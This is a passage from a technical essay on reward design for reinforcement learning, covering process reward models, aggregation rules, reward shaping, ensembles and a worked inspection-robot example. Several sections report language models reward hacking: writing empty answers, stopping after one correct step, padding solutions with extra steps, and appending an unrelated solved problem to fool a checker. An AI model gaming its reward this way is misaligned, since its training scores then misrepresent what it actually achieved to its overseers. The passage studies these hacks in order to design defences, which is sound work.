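*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used PURE's code with its own process reward models and three random seeds. The first reward model was trained on PRM800K's human labels. With the minimum as the objective and this reward model as the only source of reward, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps. Qwen learned to write empty or extremely short responses, which the reward model scored at about 0.65.

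Adding verifiable rewards for 10% of the problems didn't prevent the collapse on any of the three models, and on the smallest model the collapse came earlier. This contradicts one of PURE's main findings. The runs with step scores alone used twice PURE's learning rate, which may have made them less stable. But the mixed runs used the same learning rate as PURE's, so a difference between the scorers is a more likely explanation for their results.

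The second scorer learned from another language model's estimates of where each solution first goes wrong, without human labels. With this scorer alone, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without signs of hacking. The smaller one averaged 47.3% over three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for verifiable rewards.

Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited the second scorer by writing one correct opening step and stopping, as one would expect with a minimum. When asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it explained that there were two cases, ended its answer there and scored 0.99. The kind of hack therefore depends on the scorer as well as the aggregation function. All these runs used the minimum, so they don't test PURE's comparison of the minimum with summation.

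*ScalePRM* (2025) trained a language model to write out its checks of each step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. Using only the verdict as the reward gave an average of 41.1% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 38% for verifiable rewards. When the reward was 60% verdict and 40% average step score, the model trained on it split simple operations into needless extra steps, and this version did worst of the four compared. Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps led the model to put its whole solution into one step instead.

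Models could also exploit the verdict. Without strict format rules, they added an unrelated problem they had already solved, and the checker gave full marks for that problem instead. Penalizing responses that break the format prevents this, but changing from a sum to a minimum would not.

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the final answer more weight than the steps. A correct answer earns 2, and the text of each wrong step loses 1. Text in a wrong step still earns 1 if the final answer is correct, which is more than any text earns when the answer is wrong. When the researchers made the step penalty too large, the model wrote long series of simple, correct steps, and its final answers became less accurate.

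The right aggregation function also depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes process reward models that estimate whether a step is correct from those that estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Taking the minimum or product makes sense for scores of the first kind. With the second kind, the last score already takes the whole solution into account. If the estimated chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.9 because the model finds a good idea, the 0.3 reflects how hard the problem looked, not a mistake. For scores of this second kind, the paper found that the last score was significantly better than the minimum or product at choosing between solutions.

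*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that choosing between solutions by their maximum step score worked poorly, while using the mean or minimum worked well. One excellent step can't make up for a mistake elsewhere. Choosing between finished solutions is a much milder test than training, because the model doesn't learn from the scorer's mistakes. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude that step scores often help with selection but help less clearly in training, where final-outcome rewards can do better.

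### Limiting very high rewards

A designer can also keep the sum of rewards but limit how much any single reward can contribute. This is common in training on human preferences, where a reward model scores each complete response. Very high scores are suspect because the reward model was probably trained on few responses like those that receive them.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare the score r with the score r_ref of a response from the original model and use

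reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

This sigmoid function rises fastest when the two scores are equal and levels off at 1. A lead of 2 points gives a reward of 0.88, 4 points gives 0.98 and 8 points gives 0.9997. Raising the lead from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so the model gains little by exploiting an error that produces an extreme score.

The sigmoid preserves the ranking of individual responses but, like other inner objectives, can change the ranking of policies. Suppose one policy always leads by 2, while another leads by 8 half the time and ties the other half. The second has a higher average lead (4 against 2) but a lower average reward after the sigmoid (0.75 against 0.88).

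Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO and several versions of the reward. A language model then judged how often each trained model's responses were better than the original's, with a correction for length:

| Method | Win rate after one pass through the data (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged reward | 0.1 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 |
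| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6 |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Sigmoid | **70.8** |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits moved. As the model found higher-scoring responses, the running mean rose, which raised the upper limit. The logarithm of the sigmoid has a fixed upper limit but no lower one, so very bad responses can still produce extreme values.

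The sigmoid had little effect on the peak win rate but delayed the decline that followed, so the designer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic for extreme rewards to destabilise. With Qwen3-4B-Base, training didn't collapse even with the unchanged reward, so there was less to fix. All the tests used conversation data, where the researchers also found that DPO, a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of responses, already works well.

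### Combining several reward models

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three common ways to combine their scores, which are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Here is an example with three reward models:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
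|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | **6** | 6 |
| Exploits two of the models | 10, 10, 1 | 7 | 1 | −2 |
| Exploits all three | 9, 9, 9 | **9** | **9** | **9** |

The response that exploits two models scores higher than the honest one under the mean, but lower under the minimum and the variance penalty. The response that exploits all three scores highest under every rule, so the honest response is best under the minimum only if no response exploits all three.

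Models that learn from similar data often share errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse J scorers whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ. The error of their mean has variance

σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Adding more scorers shrinks the first term, but the variance can't fall below ρσ². In one of their tests, four scorers were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, since an error of +3 in every scorer produces the same scores as a response that is 3 points better.

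In their most detailed test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five scorers were used to select the best answer. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, while the minimum and the variance penalty each gave one for 10.8%, which is one more problem. A perfect selector would have reached 36.7%. Using five scorers instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Only 3% of the model's answers were correct, so the rules might differ more with a better model.

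Training exploits the scorers' errors more than selection does. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's step scores kept rising during training while its success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping their scores would diverge once hacking began, but the scores all rose together.

Caution can also increase reward hacking. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies models that first train on recorded data, with a penalty for moving away from their original behaviour, and then train on their own new responses. It found that a larger penalty can lead to more reward hacking, although designers usually assume that it makes the second stage safer. The paper attributes the increase to responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

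### Do people add up rewards?

So far the reward model has been wrong about single steps or responses. It can also be wrong about how people combine them. In the standard method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues applied to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. The reward model then learns a reward r for each step, assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ r in A − Σ r in B))).

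This treats human judgements as additive, but psychologists have found that people often judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. In one trial of a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most chose to repeat the longer trial.

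Both trials share the same first 60 seconds, so an additive model can fit a preference for the longer one only by giving the extra 30 seconds a positive reward. The model therefore scores mild pain above no pain, and an agent that maximises the sum could prolong the pain indefinitely.

Suppose we instead score each trial by the average of its worst and last moments, with −8 for the coldest water and −5 for the warmer water. The short trial scores −8 and the long one −6.5, which matches the participants' choice, and no pain scores 0. But an agent trained on this score would add a milder ending to every painful experience, even if the person would be better off stopping. The designer has to decide whether the agent should improve how people remember an experience or how they feel during it.

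A more flexible approach is to let the reward model learn how earlier events affect the value of later ones. In 2022, Joseph Early and colleagues did this with recurrent neural networks, which keep a running summary of their past inputs. The researchers trained the networks on scores for whole runs, then added the summary to the agent's state so the agent could use it too. The scores came from known rules instead of people, so the researchers could check what the networks had learned.

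Changyeon Kim and colleagues (2023) trained the Preference Transformer on real human choices. The model lets each step's reward depend on earlier steps and learns how much weight to give each step. On several simulated control tasks, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with a Markov reward model. This suggests that history matters when people judge behaviour, but it doesn't show that they weigh peaks and endings in particular, since a flexible model can improve its predictions in many other ways.

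## How should a designer choose an objective?

Designers who write rewards by hand can also misjudge how those rewards add up. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to train an agent in a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its goal was to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four possible states: hungry, thirsty, both or neither.

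A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms. But 97% of participants added other rewards, and 53% submitted rewards whose best policy failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and collect 0.3 per step, even though they seem to rank the four conditions sensibly. Most participants (83%) ranked conditions this way, and only about 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Nearly all participants were students and the study used a single task, so the percentages may differ in industry.

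### Trial and error

In a separate survey by the same researchers, 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error, training an agent, watching what it did and adjusting the reward. A reward designed this way may suit only the algorithm it was tested with. When Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

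In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated cars. For nine of the papers' reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and seven of the nine gave the crashing car a higher total. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox shows how easily this happens. If a car earns 1 for each of the four stretches of road it completes and then loses 1 for crashing, it scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

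The other two rewards scored the crash below staying parked but still allowed far too many crashes. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked. All eight research teams that described their design process had tuned a weighted sum by trial and error. These papers are several years old, but *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research puts too little emphasis on reward design.

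Language models can now do the trial and error by writing reward code, reading the training results and revising the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. Most of the resulting rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The paper also tested 30 design choices for these methods, and only four clearly helped.

### Six questions

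A designer can avoid many of these mistakes by answering some questions before writing any numbers:

1. Does success depend on each run, on the average run or on the best of several attempts? A patient cares about one run, a delivery firm with a quota cares about the average, and a chemist who can test eight molecules cares about the best. The number of attempts in training should match the number in use, since training on pass@8 can lower pass@1. Best-of-k training also makes sense only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

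2. Do the rewards have units of their own? If they are dollars or sensor readings, the designer should usually keep them and change how the objective combines them, as Tang and colleagues recommend. If they are invented points, changing the points may be simpler.

3. Does the best action depend on what has already happened? To check, imagine two runs that reach the same state by different paths. If the best next action differs, the state needs a summary of the past.

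4. How random is the environment? If nothing is random, the agent can maximize its best or worst reward without remembering it. Randomness also makes the first question more important. If all runs of a policy have the same return, E[f(G)] and f(E[G]) are equal.

5. Which failure is unacceptable, and how small must its probability be? A finite penalty always implies some acceptable probability of failure, so the designer should work out what it is.

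6. Is a guarantee necessary? If so, the task may need a deadline, a discount or a small number of states. Most guarantees no longer hold once a neural network replaces a table of values, and the designer then has to rely on testing.

A designer can answer the second question more easily by separating the outcomes they want from the steps that might lead to them. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest asking why each objective matters until the answer is something the designer wants for its own sake. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimize time", which the designer can measure by how long the trip takes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a simple example in which slightly confusing steps with outcomes in the reward leads to very poor results.

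The fifth question can be hard to answer in advance. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a mining company that could move most of its workers to a risky search for a larger deposit, but might then break its sales contracts. A strict constraint would forbid the search even if the likely gain were enormous. A penalty equal to the contract fine would leave out the damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. The paper proposes training policies for several estimates of that damage and letting the managers choose a policy. One network can learn all the policies if it takes the estimate as an input.

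### The main options

The most expressive ways of writing objectives are hard to optimise, so Subramani and colleagues advise designers to know a range of ways and choose according to the task.

| Objective | What it expresses | What the state must carry | What changes in the algorithm | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Total benefit | Nothing extra | Nothing | Q-learning finds a best policy in a finite environment if it keeps trying every action | Repeating a step that earns a little |
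| Long-run average | The best steady rate | Nothing extra | Subtract the average reward instead of discounting | Convergence if the agent can recover from any mistake | Ignoring early losses |
| Maximum or minimum in a run | The best or worst moment | Best or worst reward so far, unless nothing is random | Pay for changes in the record, or replace the addition in the Bellman equation | Same as for a sum if the state includes the record and the task has a fixed length | One false reading (maximum) or doing nothing (minimum) |
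| Sequence of events | Tasks with an order or conditions | State of a reward machine | Run an ordinary algorithm on the larger state | PAC learning with a deadline or a discount, but not for "eventually" | A faulty event detector |
| Function of a run's total | Targets and attitudes to risk | The stock, unless the utility is exponential | Pay for changes in the score, or learn distributions of returns | A best policy for any expected utility in an undiscounted task of fixed length | Giving up when the target is out of reach |
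| Function of averages | Quotas, fairness and even exploration | Nothing extra, but the policy may have to be random | Keep updating a temporary reward or a price | A best policy for smooth concave goals, under conditions that a table of action probabilities can meet | Good averages that hide bad runs |
| Function of one run's visits | Variety within each run | A record of visits | Pay for what each visit adds | A fixed share of the best score if returns diminish slowly | Too many possible records to learn from |
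| Best of k attempts | At least one success | Nothing extra | Reweight the sampled attempts | A gradient that is correct on average | Wrong answers that pass the checker |

### An inspection robot

Suppose a robot inspects a factory for faults and rates how serious each one is from 1 to 10. It must finish its route and keep its battery at 20% or more. Among the plans that meet both requirements, the designer wants the one with which the robot finds the most serious fault.

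A weighted sum could add up the severities, give 10 for finishing and subtract 1 for each step with the battery below 20%. A constrained sum would add up the severities but allow only plans that finish and keep the battery at 20% or more. The third option combines a minimum and a maximum. If the robot finishes and its lowest charge is at least 20%, the score is the highest severity it finds, and otherwise the score is 0.

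| Plan | Faults found | Lowest charge | Finishes | Weighted sum | Constrained sum | Minimum and maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sweep | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 35% | Yes | 22 | **12** | 3 |
| Close inspection | 1, 8 | 25% | Yes | 19 | 9 | **8** |
| Long detour | 6, 9 | 15%, for one step | Yes | **24** | Not allowed | 0 |
| Direct visit | 9 | 40% | No | 9 | Not allowed | 0 |

The designer wants the close inspection, but the weighted sum ranks the detour first. A penalty above 3 for low charge would rule out the detour, but the sweep would then rank first. No positive weights make the close inspection best, because the sweep has a higher total severity and the two plans are equal on everything else. The constrained sum protects the battery but also ranks the sweep first, even though the sweep finds only minor faults. The combination of minimum and maximum ranks the close inspection first.

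An ordinary algorithm can train on this combination if the state includes the highest severity so far, the unfinished part of the route and the battery charge. Whenever the highest severity rises, the robot earns the increase. If its charge drops below the floor or it stops before finishing the route, the run ends and it loses everything it has earned. The close inspection earns 1 and then 7, for a total of 8. The detour earns 6 and then 3 but loses all 9 when the charge falls too low. As with other rewards of this kind, these totals are correct only without discounting.

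The scores also have to make sense if the battery drains unpredictably. Knox and colleagues recommend calculating the risk at which a gamble has the same expected reward as a safe option. Suppose the close inspection drains the battery below the floor with probability p and the sweep never does. The expected scores are 8(1 − p) and 3, so the robot would choose the close inspection whenever p is below 62.5%.

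If the designer accepts a risk of at most 1% here, a failed run needs a large negative score, −L. The two plans are then equally good when

8(1 − p) − pL = 3, or p = 5/(8 + L).

Setting p to 0.01 gives L = 492. Some training code clips large rewards, so the designer should check that the software doesn't. If it clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a penalty of 492 has no more effect than a fault of severity 1. Instead of fixing the penalty in advance, the designer could set the 1% limit as a constraint and let the algorithm adjust the penalty during training.

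The designer could instead take the minimum of the battery margin and the highest severity, as in a reach-avoid problem. This gives 3 for the sweep, whose margin is 15, and 5 for the close inspection, whose margin is 5. But if the close inspection left the battery at 22%, its margin would be 2 and the sweep would score higher, although both plans keep the charge above the floor. The scale of each quantity matters in this version, while in the earlier one the charge matters only in whether it stays above the floor.

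One false report of a severe fault can determine the maximum, so the designer could also require a second reading before counting such a fault.

### Training on one objective and testing on another

The training reward doesn't have to be the true objective. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an algorithm setting chosen to help learning. This is most useful when the true objective gives little feedback. An untrained robot that never finishes its route would get the same score in every run, so the score wouldn't show which actions helped. An additive reward for each completed section of the route would give the robot something to learn from.

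The designer can then use the true objective to choose among saved versions of the policy. Suppose three versions earn average training rewards of 90, 100 and 110, and drop below the battery floor in 0.2%, 0.5% and 6% of runs. If the limit is 1%, the designer should reject the third version, even though it has the highest training reward.

Rare failures take many test runs to measure. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 runs would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A designer who wants reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1% therefore needs at least 300 runs without a failure. These should be new runs, because a version that did best among many may have been lucky in the runs used to select it.

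This approach fails if training never produces the right policy. The weighted sum in the robot example pushes the agent towards the detour or the sweep, so it may be that no saved version does the close inspection. Knox recommends plotting the true score against the training reward as training proceeds. If the training reward keeps rising while the true score falls, the agent has begun to exploit the difference between them.

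Extra training rewards need more care if the objective is non-linear. The intermediate rewards that a program can add to a reward machine shift every return from a given start by the same constant. This is harmless if the goal is the highest average return. But if the designer wants a return of at least 10 and the constant is −2, a run that earns exactly 10 without the extra rewards now scores 8 and counts as a failure. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests treating the extra rewards as a separate objective, so that the agent can still calculate the true score.

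The test score can be wrong too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined 67 policies for simulated humanoid robots meant to walk or crawl. Nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters found the movements of all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote a policy that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned similar rewards. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the behaviour, and both were authors of the paper, but the examples are so clear that other raters would probably agree. A designer should therefore watch some runs and measure anything that video doesn't show, such as force.

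### The discount as a training aid

Knox similarly distinguishes two discount factors. One is part of the problem and determines how the designer scores a policy. The other is a setting of the algorithm, and lowering it makes learning more stable but gives less weight to later rewards.

Driving software often takes ten steps per second, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its full value, and a crash a minute away counts for about 0.2%. An algorithm may still learn to drive well with this discount, because avoiding immediate dangers also helps in the long run. But if a designer used the same discount to score the policy, a crash after the first minute would barely change the score.

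In one of Knox's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later. Either choice takes two steps. With γ below 0.5, the agent always takes the 1 and, in the long run, earns half as much as it could. The designer would see this by comparing average reward per step, but not by comparing discounted returns.

Knox recommends scoring any task that ends without applying a discount, whatever discount the algorithm uses in training. The designer can then train with several values of γ and compare the results on the same scale. For tasks that never end, the average reward per step can replace the discounted sum. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that nobody has established that a fixed discount is suitable for general use, such as modelling human preferences. A discount belongs in the true objective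 if it represents something real, such as the chance that a project loses its funding.

### Reasons to stay additive

Most reinforcement learning software expects one reward per step and adds the rewards up, so a designer with an additive objective can use well-tested code. An additive objective also lets the agent learn from single steps, which keeps the noise in its updates low.

Additive rewards are also easier to debug. The detour's total of 24 is 15 for faults plus 10 for finishing minus 1 for low charge, so the designer can see that the penalty is too small. A maximum or minimum depends on only one moment of the run. Shi and Knox add that weighted sums work with techniques such as successor features, which let an agent reuse what it has learned when the weights change.

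Shi and Knox also propose a way to set the weights without trial and error. A program presents a person with two imaginary results, such as a faster trip and a cheaper one, and the person's choice rules out some of the possible weights. With two terms, only the ratio of their weights matters. If each choice halves the range of possible ratios, ten choices narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The method assumes that the person chooses consistently, and Shi and Knox develop the theory without testing it on people.

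Before training, the designer can also list pairs of runs in which one is clearly better and check that the reward function scores that run higher, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car and the crash. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns such comparisons into a score for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, though the score is only as reliable as the preferences given.

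Knox advises designers to start with a weighted sum and try hard to make it work. A good reason to abandon the sum is a pair of runs, like the sweep and the close inspection, that it ranks wrongly whatever the weights. Even then, the designer can first try a non-linear function of each step's reward, which keeps the objective additive. If the robot earns the square of each severity, the sweep scores 4 × 9 = 36 and the close inspection scores 1 + 64 = 65. The constrained sum then favors the right plan, and the robot doesn't need to remember its highest severity. But a sweep that found eight faults of severity 3 would score 72, more than the close inspection, so in a factory with many minor faults the designer would need a steeper function or the maximum itself.
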